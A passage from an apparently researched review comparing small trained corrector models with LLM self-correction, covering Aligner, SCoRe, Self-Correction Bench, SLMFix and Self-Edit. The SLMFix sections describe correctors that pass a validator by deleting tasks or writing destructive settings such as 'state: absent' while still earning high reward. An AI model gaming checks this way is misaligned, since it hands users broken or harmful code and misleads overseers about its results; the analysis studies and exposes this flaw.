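An operator can also run the corrector on everything, keep both versions and have a selector choose between them. The choice affects accuracy only when one version is right and the other is wrong. If the selector picks the right one with probability $s$, the change in accuracy is

$$(1-p)fs - pb(1-s)$$

With the same corrector and drafts that are 95% right, the selector has to choose correctly 76% of the time to break even. At 80%, it gains a quarter of a point. A perfect selector would gain 1.5 points, because the corrector can fix only 1.5 answers in every 100. When drafts are this accurate, the operator might reasonably decide that a corrector isn't worth running.

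The available evidence is indirect because it comes from selectors that choose among several drafts. Vernikos and colleagues tested one that picks the draft most similar to the others. On grammar, it lowered PaLM's score from 59.9 to 58.9. On restaurant descriptions and translation, it gained 0.6 and 0.7 points, less than a third of the gain from a selector that could see the reference answer. In *DICE*'s comparison, BBox-Adapter, which trains a small model to score the large model's answers and keep the best, lowered GPT-4.1-mini's GSM8K accuracy from 96.2% to 92.0%. Choosing between a draft and its correction may be easier because the selector can focus on where they differ, but a small selector could still have trouble judging mathematics that it can't do.

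### Where a weaker model can still help

A small corrector is most likely to do harm on tasks that require knowledge and reasoning, because the upstream model is usually better at them. The risk is lower for tone, format and policy, where the right output depends partly on what the operator wants. The corrector may have learned these preferences from thousands of examples that the upstream model has never seen.

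Format is the clearest case. Given two examples, Qwen2.5-72B used the XML template correctly on only 4.8% of MATH problems, and showing it its badly formatted answers and asking it to try again made no difference. A half-billion-parameter model trained without drafts got the format right 94.6% of the time but solved only 12.4% of the problems. DICE combines the two, using the large model for the mathematics and the small one for the format. It got the format right 99.4% of the time and solved 79.0% of the problems.

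This advantage can disappear when the upstream model changes. GPT-4.1-mini was already good at following the template, and DICE raised its average accuracy across the five benchmarks by only 0.6 points.

There is some evidence from translation that a corrector can learn a style. Chatterjee and colleagues found that the best post-editor in 2018 improved phrase-based drafts by 9.5 BLEU points when they compared its output with the human editors' versions, but by only 6.5 points when they compared it with independent translations. They attribute the difference to the post-editor having learned the editors' style. A company with its own preferred vocabulary would want that kind of improvement, even if it raised scores on a general measure of translation quality by less.

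Policy works in a similar way. Suppose an insurer forbids its chatbot to promise that a claim will succeed. A strong model may often break this rule because nobody trained it on the rule, while a small corrector could learn to remove such promises. But the corrector rewrites the whole answer, so it can introduce a factual mistake while removing the promise. Ji and colleagues may have seen this with GPT-4, whose answers became more harmless but slightly less reliable on TruthfulQA after Aligner corrected them.

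The break-even rule therefore applies to each requirement separately. If 70% of the insurer's drafts follow the policy, a corrector that fixes 80% of violations and introduces new ones in 2% of compliant drafts would raise compliance by 22.6 percentage points. If 95% of the drafts are factually right, and the same corrector fixes 5% of factual errors but breaks 3% of right answers, it would lower factual accuracy by 2.6 points. The insurer would then have to decide whether a forbidden promise costs it more than a wrong fact.

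## Trained correctors and self-correction compared

An insurer that wants to keep forbidden promises out of its chatbot's answers could add a separate corrector model. It may be able to do without one by prompting or training the chatbot's own model to reread each answer and remove any such promises. Researchers call both of these methods self-correction. The three approaches differ in what new information goes into the revision.

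If the insurer only prompts the model to revise its draft, the second prompt can add new information. A rule against promises could help, but the insurer could have put that rule in the first prompt and skipped the revision. If the second prompt only asks the model to check its work, the only new information is the model's own draft. This is called intrinsic self-correction, and it can work only if the model finds mistakes in a finished text more easily than it avoids them while writing.

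Training a model to revise its own drafts adds information from an answer key, a reward model or examples of good revisions. The same weights write the draft and the revision, so this training can also improve the draft and leave less to correct.

A separate corrector can learn from the same supervision, and it also adds what it learned in pretraining. But it gets the upstream model's knowledge only through the draft, whereas a large model revising its own answer can use everything it has learned.

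### Aligner against self-critique

Ji and colleagues compared Aligner-7B with two ways of prompting an upstream model to revise its own answers. The first uses prompts from Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method in which a model criticises and rewrites its answers according to written principles. Anthropic used the rewrites as training data, but this comparison used only the prompts. The second is self-critique, in which the model looks for weaknesses in its answer. Each figure below is the net win rate of the revised answers over the same model's drafts.

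| Upstream model and measure | Constitutional AI prompts | Self-critique | Aligner-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, helpfulness | 20.0% | 26.6% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4, harmlessness | 9.7% | 15.3% | 26.9% |
| Alpaca2-7B, helpfulness | 20.0% | 30.1% | 36.6% |
| Alpaca2-7B, harmlessness | 24.1% | 14.4% | 58.9% |
| Beaver-7B, helpfulness | 5.0% | 12.8% | 15.4% |
| Beaver-7B, harmlessness | 7.7% | −11.6% | 9.0% |
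| Llama2-13B-Chat, helpfulness | −0.5% | 15.0% | 17.8% |
| Llama2-13B-Chat, harmlessness | 27.4% | 11.1% | 19.5% |

Ji and colleagues conclude that Aligner outperforms both baselines, Constitutional AI prompts and self-critique, but it leads in only six of the eight comparisons. On GPT-4, the strongest of the four models, both kinds of prompting improved helpfulness more than Aligner did. Averaged over the four models, Aligner and self-critique improved helpfulness by almost the same amount (21.8% and 21.1%). Aligner's main advantage is in harmlessness, which it improved by an average of 28.5%, compared with 17.2% for the Constitutional AI prompts and 7.3% for self-critique.

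Aligner was also trained on 50,000 examples, while the prompted models had no training for the task. The comparison helps an operator choose between a ready-made corrector and a prompt. It can't show that a separate model is better at revising, because the upstream model might have done just as well with the same training.

The table also has no head-to-head results between methods. A method that slightly improves most answers can have a high net win rate over the drafts and still lose to one that greatly improves fewer answers.

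The Alpaca2-7B row may not compare results from the same model. Aligner's figures are averages of its BeaverTails and HarmfulQA results, which Ji and colleagues also report separately. The figures in this row match their separate results for Alpaca-7B, a different model. Either the row is mislabeled, or the prompts and the corrector were tested on drafts from different models.

A stronger argument for the corrector is that it takes less compute. In the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model, a 7-billion-parameter corrector needed about 7.6 trillion operations to rewrite an answer. The large model would need about 76 trillion to write a revision of the same length, or 29 trillion if the software had kept the calculations from the first pass. Writing a critique first would add more. This advantage disappears when the upstream model also has 7 billion parameters.

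### What prompting did to right answers

The best-known evidence against intrinsic self-correction comes from *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), in which Huang, Chen and colleagues had models answer a question, review the answer and answer again. They tested GPT-3.5 on the full test sets and the other models on 200 questions from each.

| Model and test | Draft accuracy | After one round | After two rounds | Right drafts broken in round one, at least |
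|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 1.1% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 49.7% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 3.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, GSM8K | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% | 3.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, CommonsenseQA | 84.0% | 81.5% | 83.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama2-70B-Chat, GSM8K | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% | 29.8% |
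| Llama2-70B-Chat, CommonsenseQA | 64.0% | 37.5% | 36.5% | 41.4% |

The last column follows from the fall in accuracy. GPT-3.5 lost 37.7 points on CommonsenseQA, so it must have changed almost half of its right answers to wrong ones, or more if it also fixed some wrong answers. On GSM8K, it kept its first answer 74.7% of the time after two rounds, and its changes more often made a right answer wrong than a wrong one right.

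The review prompt probably caused some of this damage. In one example, GPT-3.5 correctly calculates that a man who eats two yogurts a day, at four for $5, spends $75 in 30 days. When it is then asked to find problems with its answer, it reports a mistake. GPT-4 Turbo's GSM8K score fell by only one question out of 200 when the prompt just asked whether the answer was correct, but the same prompt lowered Llama2-70B-Chat's CommonsenseQA score from 64% to 24%.

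*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) disputes the general conclusion, reporting that models can correct themselves if the prompt is unbiased and the temperature is zero, meaning the model always picks the most probable next token. But Huang and colleagues had already tested GPT-4 Turbo and Llama2-70B-Chat at zero temperature, with a prompt that described the answer as possibly correct or incorrect, and accuracy still fell. The later paper's experiments cover four models and six datasets without error bars, so they are weak evidence that the ability is universal.

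Some earlier successes of self-correction had simpler explanations. In one task, the model had to write a text containing 20 to 30 given concepts, but in the original experiment the instruction to include all of them was clear only in the revision step. Revision raised coverage from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirement in the first prompt, GPT-3.5 covered 81.8% of the concepts without revision, and revising lowered that to 75.1%.

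Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found similar problems across the field in their survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* They concluded that no major study had shown prompted self-correction working on general tasks under fair conditions. Some studies used the answer key to decide when to stop, and others started from drafts that a better prompt would have improved. Kamoi and colleagues include Constitutional AI's revisions in the latter group, because the first prompt didn't ask for a harmless answer. The same objection applies to Aligner, whose prompt asks for a more helpful and harmless answer. Ji and colleagues' comparison has no baseline in which the upstream model receives that instruction before writing the draft.

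The survey makes an exception for tasks where checking is much easier than answering. If a model lists politicians born in New York, it can check each name with a separate question. Evidence in the prompt may help in a similar way. In *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (Candussio, 2026), models proposed an answer, commented on it and then decided, with the relevant passages supplied at every stage. This beat ordinary step-by-step prompting but took more computation.

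### Training a model to revise itself

Reinforcement learning produced much better results. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) introduced SCoRe, a Google DeepMind method that trains one model to answer a question and then revise its answer. Training uses an answer key to compute the reward, but the model has no access to the key afterwards.

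The obvious approach is to reward the model for right answers on both attempts. Kumar and colleagues found that this doesn't teach revision. A model can earn the full reward on the training problems by getting better at its first answer and then repeating it. SCoRe therefore has two stages:

1. The model earns reward for right second answers, while a penalty keeps its first answers close to those of the original model. It can succeed only by changing its second answers.
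2. The model earns reward for both answers, plus a bonus for improvement.

If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the bonus is

$$\alpha\,(r_2 - r_1)$$

where $\alpha$ sets its size. Fixing a wrong answer earns $\alpha$, breaking a right one costs $\alpha$, and repeating an answer earns nothing extra.

The table gives results for Gemini 1.5 Flash on 500 MATH problems. Self-Refine is a prompting method. Pair-SFT fine-tunes the model itself on wrong answers paired with right ones, whereas Welleck and colleagues used such pairs to train a separate corrector. The fix and break rates are calculated from the shares of problems whose answers changed.

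| Method | First answer right | Second answer right | Fix rate | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, prompted to revise | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| Self-Refine | 52.8% | 51.8% | 6.8% | 8.0% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11.3% | 6.9% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% |

SCoRe raised the share of wrong drafts that self-correction fixes by about half and cut the share of correct drafts that it makes wrong by more than 90%. Self-correction therefore improves overall accuracy as long as fewer than 86% of drafts are correct, compared with 24% before SCoRe.

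The 15.6% gain reported in the abstract is the difference between SCoRe's gain of 4.4 points from revising and the original model's loss of 11.2 points. An operator could have avoided that loss by not asking the original model to revise. A more useful baseline is the same model trained by reinforcement learning to answer once, which got 61.8% right. SCoRe's final answers were right 2.6 points more often, a difference of 13 problems, but SCoRe used two attempts per problem.

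Kumar and colleagues also tested whether revising is a good use of extra computation. A majority vote among 32 separate attempts at each problem raised accuracy by 7.4 points. When 16 of the 32 answers were revisions of the other 16, accuracy rose by 10.5 points.

With SCoRe, Gemini 1.0 Pro solved 52.4% of the programming problems in HumanEval on its first attempt and 64.6% on its second. With Pair-SFT, its score fell from 56.1% to 54.3%, even though Pair-SFT was almost as good as SCoRe at repairing a fixed set of another model's programs (59.8% against 60.6%). A model's drafts change as it trains, so it can learn to fix mistakes that it no longer makes. A separate corrector avoids this problem as long as the upstream model stays the same. Kumar and colleagues consider the need to run several models a disadvantage of separate correctors, but they don't test a separate corrector.

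### Mistakes that a model misses in its own answer

A model may fail to correct its answer because it can't recognise the mistake, or because it doesn't start looking for one. To separate the two, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. For example, a typical model corrects a user who writes that 1 + 1 is 3, but leaves the statement alone when it appears in its own reply. Tsui defines the "blind spot" as

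$$1 - \frac{\text{accuracy when the error is the model's}}{\text{accuracy when the error is the user's}}$$

"Self-Correction Bench" measures how much less often a model corrects an error in its own reply than the same error in a user's message. This "blind spot" rate is 0% if the model corrects both equally often and 100% if it never corrects the error in its own reply. The average was 64.5% across 14 open models without special training in reasoning.

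This seems to favour a separate corrector, since every draft it reads comes from another model. But the 64.5% is for errors that Tsui inserted. When the models were shown their own real mistakes as someone else's, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. They missed the rest whether the mistakes were presented as their own or as someone else's, so moving a draft into a new conversation is unlikely to replace a corrector that has learned something new.

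Whether the error appears to be the user's or the model's own may not fully explain the gap either. The model is expected to reply to a user's message but can easily stop after a finished answer. Tsui acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. But every test answer contained an error, so the experiment doesn't show how often "Wait" would make a model change a correct answer. Huang and colleagues' results are a reason to check how often that happens before using the method.

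Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, had little or no blind spot. Tsui attributes this largely to their training data. Words such as "Wait" and "However" are rare in ordinary fine-tuning examples, but the typical example written by a reasoning model contains between 30 and 170 of them. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 such examples reduced its blind spot by 76%.

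*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports that ordinary models, those not trained as reasoning models, can also sometimes recover from errors inserted into their reasoning. This is compatible with Tsui's result, in which ordinary models still recovered from errors in their own replies about a third as often as from errors in a user's message.

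More recently, *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) trained models to judge whether their own solutions are right. The models also became better at judging other models' solutions and at recovering when part of their reasoning had been corrupted. Models trained only to solve problems improved little at judging solutions, and sometimes got worse.

Current reasoning models do much of their revising before the user sees an answer, so the 2023 finding that models can't correct their own reasoning shouldn't be applied to them. The mistakes left for a corrector are also probably harder to find, and a corrector that reads only the final answer can't tell which alternatives the model has already rejected. None of the eleven upstream models in Ji and colleagues' main tests was a reasoning model.

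### When the model revising itself is small

Small models make more mistakes than larger ones but are worse at finding them. Zhang and colleagues trained models of up to 13 billion parameters on critiques of the models' own wrong answers. The models improved notably when a checker based on GPT-4 decided which answers to revise, but had limited success when they decided for themselves. The setup with the GPT-4 checker is only partly self-correction, because the checker gave the models information from a much stronger model.

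İşcan (2026), in *Selection Without Signal, Recovery Through Expression*, tested 26 ways of selecting, checking or repairing programs from code models of at most about 1.5 billion parameters, without training the models further. The baseline generated several programs and kept the first that passed the visible tests. With the same number of model calls, none of the 26 methods produced more programs that passed the hidden tests than the baseline.

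One reason is that the models often produced no correct program. On 30 hard tasks, with 16 attempts at each, they produced no correct program for 16 of the tasks. More capable models wrote programs that were mostly right already if they passed the visible tests, so there was little to correct.

Accuracy improved only when ordinary software recovered correct programs that the test system had discarded, for instance because a function was called "Add" instead of "add". This raised the number of HumanEval+ tasks one 1.3-billion-parameter model solved from 29 to 41. A corrector that makes the same kind of repair can also raise its score, so a fair test should fix the formatting of all the answers before comparing them.

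These results show that extra processing has to beat the simpler option of asking the model again. They aren't evidence against trained correctors, because İşcan's methods had no training data to learn from.

### A fair comparison

Suppose a developer has 50,000 triples of a question, a draft and a correction, and a 70-billion-parameter open model whose weights they can change. To find out whether a separate corrector is worth having, they could compare these systems:

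- the large model with the correction instructions in its first prompt;
- the large model prompted to revise its draft, with a few of the triples as worked examples;
- the large model fine-tuned to give the corrections directly, without reading drafts;
- the large model fine-tuned to turn its drafts into the corrections;
- a 7-billion-parameter corrector trained on the same triples;
- the large model answering several times, with a vote or a scoring program choosing the answer.

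The most important comparison is between the two systems that learn to rewrite drafts, because they differ only in which model does the revising. If the large model does better, its extra knowledge is worth the extra computation. If the two do equally well, the small corrector is the better choice because it uses less computation. The version trained without drafts shows whether a revision step is needed.

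The developer can't give both models the same data and the same amount of training computation, because each example takes about ten times as much computation with the larger model. They could use the same data and report how much computation each model used. In use, one self-revision by the large model would take as much computation as four to ten corrections, so the corrector should also get several attempts. Any test results, retrieved documents or answer keys available to one system should be available to the others.

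Judges should compare the final answers without knowing which system wrote them. The test also needs enough correct drafts to measure how often each system makes them wrong. İşcan calculates that a method must go 45 trials without doing harm to show, with 90% confidence, that it does harm less than 5% of the time. By the same formula, showing that it does harm less than 1% of the time takes 230 trials without harm.

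The published comparisons meet only some of these conditions.

| Comparison | Training data | Computation when answering | Feedback when answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues: Aligner and prompted self-revision | Only Aligner has corrections | Not matched | None for either |
| Ji and colleagues: Aligner and a fine-tuned Alpaca-7B | Same | Aligner adds a second model | None for either |
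| Kumar and colleagues: SCoRe and other self-revision training | Same problems, similar training budget | Two answers each | None for either |
| Huang and colleagues: debate and majority voting | None for either | Same number of answers | None for either |
| İşcan: 26 methods and repeated sampling | None for either | Same number of model calls | Same visible tests |

For a trained corrector, the closest comparison with self-correction uses a fine-tuned Alpaca-7B. Ji and colleagues trained the model on the corrections in their dataset, then compared its answers with Aligner's rewrites of the original Alpaca-7B's drafts. Aligner won by a net 23.1% on helpfulness but only 0.4% on harmlessness, so for harmlessness, training the model directly worked about as well as adding a corrector. The helpfulness result is encouraging, but Aligner's 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions are built on Llama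 2, a stronger model than the original Llama on which Alpaca-7B is based. The fine-tuned model also had no chance to revise its answer.

A self-correction method can beat a single answer but lose to a baseline that uses as much computation. In Huang and colleagues' comparison on GSM8K, three copies of GPT-3.5 that debated their answers scored 83.0%, while a single answer scored 76.7%. But the debate used nine answers per question, and a majority vote among nine separate answers scored 88.2%.

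Kumar et al. and İşcan match their conditions reasonably well, but neither tests a separately trained corrector. None of these studies trains a large model and a small one to revise the same drafts under the same conditions, so it remains open whether a separate corrector revises better than the upstream model could with the same training.

The choice is simpler for a closed model that the vendor won't fine-tune. The operator can compare the corrector with a better first prompt, a prompted revision and a vote among several answers, using a few hundred of their own questions and the prices they pay.

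## Small models that repair code from larger models

A corrector for ordinary prose has to detect errors from the draft alone, but for code, a validator can detect some errors first. A validator is a program, such as a parser, type checker or test suite, that reports errors in generated code. If it runs between the upstream model and the corrector, programs with no detected errors can go straight to the user, and only the rest need correction. The corrector can then break a correct program only if the validator wrongly rejects it, so the break-even rule is much less of a problem when the upstream model is strong.

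The validator also gives the corrector information that the upstream model didn't have when it wrote the program, such as the error message "NameError: name 'i' is not defined" and a line number. The upstream model could use the same information to revise its own program, though, so a separate corrector is useful only if it is cheaper to run or better trained for repair.

### SLMFix and one repair by hand

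In *SLMFix*, Fu, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe a system of this kind for domain-specific languages, which are programming languages made for one type of work. They tested it on Ansible (for setting up computers), Bash (operating-system commands) and SQL (database queries), and a revised version adds Lean (proofs that a computer can check). Ansible and Lean have little public code for models to learn from.

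The upstream model, whose weights stay frozen, writes a program from the user's request, and the validator checks the program. If the validator finds an error, the request, the program and the error messages go to the corrector, a half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder. The corrector rewrites the program, and the user gets the result.

An Ansible program, or playbook, is a list of tasks with settings. Suppose a user called Ann wants a private folder for her own programs, and the upstream model writes this task:

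```yaml
- name: Create Ann's bin folder
  file:
    path: /home/ann/bin
    state: folder
    owner: ann
    mode: "0700"
```

Ansible doesn't accept `folder` as a value for `state`. Once the validator reports this error, the corrector only has to copy the task and change `folder` to `directory`. The fix takes some knowledge of Ansible's vocabulary but no planning, so it suits a small model.

Ansible also accepts the value `absent`, which deletes the folder and everything in it. If a corrector wrote `state: absent`, the playbook would pass the validator but do the opposite of what Ann wanted.

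### A reward for validity and similarity

Fu and colleagues train the SLMFix corrector with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that DICE also uses, which scores each output against the average for a group of outputs from the same input. The training may have departed from standard GRPO, because two reported details don't fit the method. An appendix to the revised version describes sampling one program per input, which would make the group average equal to that program's own reward. The first version lists a learning rate for a "critic model", a second network that predicts rewards, which GRPO doesn't use.

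The reward combines two scores. Let $v$ be 1 if the repaired program passes the validator and 0 if it doesn't. Let $s$ be its similarity to a reference program, from 0 to 1, and let $w$ be the share of programs in the current training batch that pass the validator. Then the reward is

$$r = (1-w)\,v + w\,s$$

When few repairs pass, $w$ is small and the reward depends mostly on validity. As more repairs pass, the weight moves to similarity.

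For Ansible, the similarity score is the share of the reference's settings that appear with the same values in the matching task, averaged over all tasks. If the reference for Ann's folder has the four settings above with `state: directory`, the faulty draft and the version with `absent` each match three of the four and score 0.75. The table gives the reward for each.

| Output | Valid | Similarity | Reward at $w=0.2$ | Reward at $w=0.5$ | Reward at $w=0.9$ |
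|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `state: folder` (unchanged) | No | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.375 | 0.675 |
| `state: directory` | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| `state: absent` | Yes | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.875 | 0.775 |

Without clamping, the formula gives the `absent` repair 0.95 when 20% of the batch passes and 0.775 when 90% passes. Fu and colleagues clamp $w$ at 0.5 "to avoid overemphasizing syntactic correctness", but don't say whether 0.5 is its minimum or maximum.

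If 0.5 is the lowest value, the two rewards become 0.875 and 0.775, and validity never counts for more than half. If 0.5 is the highest value, they become 0.95 and 0.875, and validity never counts for less than half. Only the first reading fits the stated purpose. However, Fu and colleagues describe training as concentrating on validity at the beginning, and under this reading it never does. An invalid program can also earn a higher reward than a valid one. At $w=0.9$, an invalid program with a similarity of 0.9 earns 0.81, while a valid program with a similarity of 0.5 earns 0.55.

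On either reading, the playbook that deletes Ann's folder scores at least 0.775 out of 1. The metric weights every setting equally, so an error in the decisive word lowers the score no more than an error in the file permissions.

The reward needs to include both validity and similarity. When Fu and colleagues used only validity to train a corrector for playbooks written by the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the pass rate rose from 19.6% to 99.0%, but similarity barely changed, from 0.201 to 0.206. With only similarity in the reward, similarity reached 0.405, but just 22.5% of playbooks passed. With both, 94.3% passed and similarity was 0.346. When they used the same reinforcement learning method for writing playbooks from scratch, only 48.8% passed, which supports the idea that repairing playbooks is easier for a small model than writing them.

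### Results in four languages

The corrector needs little hand-made data. For each language, Fu and colleagues chose 20 requests with reference programs, then had five open code models each write ten programs per request. This produced 1,000 drafts per language with realistic mistakes, and 393 of the Ansible drafts were used for training.

The table gives the first version's results with Qwen2.5-Coder 7B as the upstream model. "Pass" is the share of programs that pass the validator. Fu and colleagues retrained Self-Edit, an earlier repair method described below, for the comparison.

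| Method | Ansible: pass | Ansible: similarity | Bash: pass | Bash: similarity | SQL: pass | SQL: similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream model alone | 59.4% | 0.310 | 98.8% | 0.498 | 97.8% | 0.567 |
| Upstream model fine-tuned | 71.8% | 0.356 | 99.7% | 0.550 | 77.9% | 0.564 |
| Five examples in the prompt | 65.6% | 0.339 | 99.3% | 0.514 | 97.7% | 0.610 |
| Self-correction with error messages | 60.7% | 0.315 | 99.1% | 0.499 | 98.4% | 0.567 |
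| Self-Edit | 61.4% | 0.283 | 99.7% | 0.497 | 97.8% | 0.564 |
| SLMFix | 97.8% | 0.397 | 99.8% | 0.501 | 99.7% | 0.569 |

Of 596 Ansible playbooks, 242 failed before correction and 13 failed afterwards. The upstream model, given the same error messages, repaired hardly any.

There was little to repair in Bash and SQL. SLMFix reduced failing Bash commands from 7 to 1 out of 585, and failing SQL queries from 23 to 3 out of 1,034. Fine-tuning the upstream model, or giving it examples, brought its Bash commands closer to the references than SLMFix did. This is expected, because almost 99% of the commands passed the validator and so never reached the corrector, even if they didn't do what the user wanted.

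On Ansible, fine-tuning was also competitive with SLMFix for one upstream model, StarCoder2 7B. The fine-tuned model passed 89.6% of the time, compared with 95.6% for the original model with SLMFix, but its playbooks were slightly more similar to the references (0.338 against 0.320).

The revised version adds GPT-5.4 mini, a more recent OpenAI model. Only 25.0% of its playbooks passed the Ansible validator. Self-correction raised this to 36.7%, examples in the prompt to 71.3% and SLMFix to 92.5%. But SLMFix also took the playbooks slightly further from the intended result, lowering their average similarity to the references from 0.324 to 0.307.

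Fu and colleagues report an improvement of about 40% in pass rates for the two languages with little public code, Ansible and Lean. They also claim the highest pass rates overall, but their Lean results contradict this. On SQL, running the queries against test suites showed little or no gain from correction.

A validator for Lean could in principle check much more than one for Ansible. If Lean's type checker accepts a complete proof, the theorem holds as stated, and the remaining risk is that the statement doesn't match the request. Fu and colleagues describe their Lean validator as the built-in parser, which would check only syntax, but their repair prompt mentions feedback from the type checker.

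### Repairs that pass the validator and do the wrong thing

Fu and colleagues show three Ansible repairs that made the playbook worse. In one, the request is to set up and configure Docker, a program for running software in isolated containers. The upstream model's playbook installs two packages and starts the Docker service, but the corrector's version installs only one package and doesn't start the service.

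Another request is for a test environment with a changed hosts file, an updated package list and the download tool wget. The corrector keeps the first task and deletes the other two. The third request is for a user group, a user and a private folder. The corrector replaces four sensible tasks with one that writes a malformed line into the system's list of groups, so the code never creates the user or the folder.

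Deleting a task is an easy way to remove any error the validator found in it. The similarity score should discourage this, since it falls when a task from the reference is missing. But if the reward depends heavily on validity, a short playbook that passes can still score higher than a complete one that fails. An operator could catch many of these cases with a short script that compares the tasks before and after correction and rejects any repair that drops one.

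The original playbooks in all three examples look like ordinary, working Ansible. Astrogator, the validator that Fu and colleagues use for Ansible, accepts only a subset of the language, so it may reject playbooks that would run. This could explain why a model as capable as GPT-5.4 mini passes only a quarter of the time and why a few examples in its prompt nearly triple its pass rate. If so, the corrector is partly learning which features of Ansible Astrogator accepts, and some of its "repairs" change playbooks that already worked.

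Fu and colleagues use similarity because test suites take a lot of work to write. They checked this measure against real tests, counting a program as correct if its similarity was at least 0.8. For SQL, the measure and the tests agreed on 76% of programs. Nearly every query that met the threshold passed its tests, but so did many that fell below it, because there is often more than one way to write a query.

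For Ansible, classifying playbooks as correct when their similarity was at least 0.8 agreed with the test results on 84.2% of 1,260 playbooks. This is only slightly better than calling every playbook wrong, which would have been right 81.6% of the time because 1,028 failed their tests. Of the 145 playbooks with a similarity of at least 0.8, 56 failed, and of the 232 that passed, 143 scored below 0.8. A rise in average similarity is therefore weak evidence that more playbooks work.

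### Self-Edit and the use of test results

Two years before SLMFix, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Edit*, trained a much smaller corrector, with 110 million parameters, for programming-contest problems. Despite the name, a separate model edits the code. Each problem comes with an example input and the expected output. After the upstream model writes a program, ordinary software runs it on the example and writes a comment describing the result. If the program crashes, the comment contains the faulty line and the error message. If it gives a wrong answer, the comment contains the input, the expected output and the actual output. The corrector reads the problem, the program and the comment, then writes a new program.

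One faulty program can have up to 15 correct programs as training targets, because a problem can be solved in many ways. The corrector needs to produce only one of them, so Zhang and colleagues changed the training objective. Ordinary training makes the largest updates for tokens to which the model assigns a low probability. Self-Edit multiplies each token's update by the token's current probability, so a target token with a probability of 0.1 has a tenth of its usual influence. Training therefore favors solutions close to those the corrector can already write, which should make it easier for the corrector to learn to copy parts of the draft.

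When GPT-3 wrote the original programs, correction raised the share of problems solved from 26.6% to 32.4% on 598 development problems. On the 5,000 problems of the main test, the share rose only from 7.48% to 7.94%, or 23 more problems. The main test has harder problems and an average of 21 hidden tests for each, compared with four in the development set. With fewer tests, a wrong program is more likely to pass by luck. The researchers also used the development set to choose which version of the corrector to test.

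When GPT-3 edited its own programs using the same comments, it reached 8.94% on the main test, a gain of 73 problems. It therefore made better use of the error messages than a trained corrector about 1,600 times smaller, but this required a second call to GPT-3. In Zhang and colleagues' demonstration, GPT-3 took about 8.4 seconds to write a program and the corrector took 3.7 seconds to edit it.

The corrector worked better when it was trained with comments. For programs by a 110-million-parameter upstream model, it raised the development score from 4.8% to 11.4%, compared with 9.4% for a corrector trained without comments. On the harder main test, the version without comments solved no more problems than the upstream model alone when each problem got five or ten attempts. Correcting each program a second time made the main test results worse, perhaps because the corrector had learned to edit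 the upstream model's programs and not its own.

### Finding the mistake

An error message can be enough to fix a misspelled setting, because it identifies both the place and the problem. If the message only reports that the program printed 0 when it should have printed 1, someone still has to find the mistake.

In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) separated explaining a mistake from fixing it. A model wrote programs, and software ran them against the tests. For each failure, a model explained the mistake, and the programming model used the explanation to write a new version. They compared this method with writing the same total number of programs from scratch, since an operator with a test suite can keep generating programs until one passes.

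When the same model wrote and repaired the code, repair was often no better than writing new programs. On 300 contest and interview problems, GPT-4 solved 5% more problems when it wrote ten programs and repaired each once than when it wrote 20 new ones. When it wrote two programs and repaired each ten times, it solved 3% fewer than when it wrote 22 new ones. A varied set of first attempts is more likely to include one that is nearly right, and repeatedly repairing a hopeless program doesn't help.

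Repairs improved when a stronger model or a person explained the mistakes. When GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 explained the mistakes of Code Llama, a 13-billion-parameter open model, Code Llama's repairs beat both its own self-repair and new attempts at every budget. GPT-4's explanations did the same for GPT-3.5's repairs. The budget in the main comparison counts only programs, so it does not include the stronger model's explanations. Even GPT-4 benefited from human explanations. When sixteen people explained the mistakes in 40 of its failed programs, the share of its repairs that passed rose from 33.3% to 52.6%, and on the hardest problems from 3.7% to 14.7%. Olausson and colleagues judged 32 of GPT-4's 80 explanations to be clearly inaccurate, compared with 7 of the 80 human ones.

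These results suggest that a small corrector works best when the validator has already found the mistake. Otherwise, the corrector must diagnose the mistake itself, which GPT-4 often did incorrectly.

Another option is to train a model to diagnose errors and leave the rewriting to a larger one. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduces CTRL, which trains a critic to comment on programs so that another model can revise them. On contest problems, the share solved rose from 7.88% with a single unrevised program to 11.76% with the trained critic's feedback. The critic learned from programs by Qwen2.5-Coder but also helped GPT-4o, a stronger model. This is better evidence than Aligner's that a weaker model can help a stronger one, because much of what Aligner learned came from GPT-4's edits. CTRL's gains were larger on harder problems, where Self-Edit's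 were smallest.

### Learning from developers' bug fixes

Correctors trained on bug fixes from open-source projects have performed poorly, even though these fixes are plentiful and each includes the code before and after the change.

In *Syntax Is Not Enough*, Samant (2025) trained CodeT5-small, a model with 60 million parameters, on 52,364 pairs of faulty and fixed Java code. A parser accepted 94% of its outputs, but none matched the developer's fix. In eight of ten test cases examined closely, the model had copied the faulty code unchanged.

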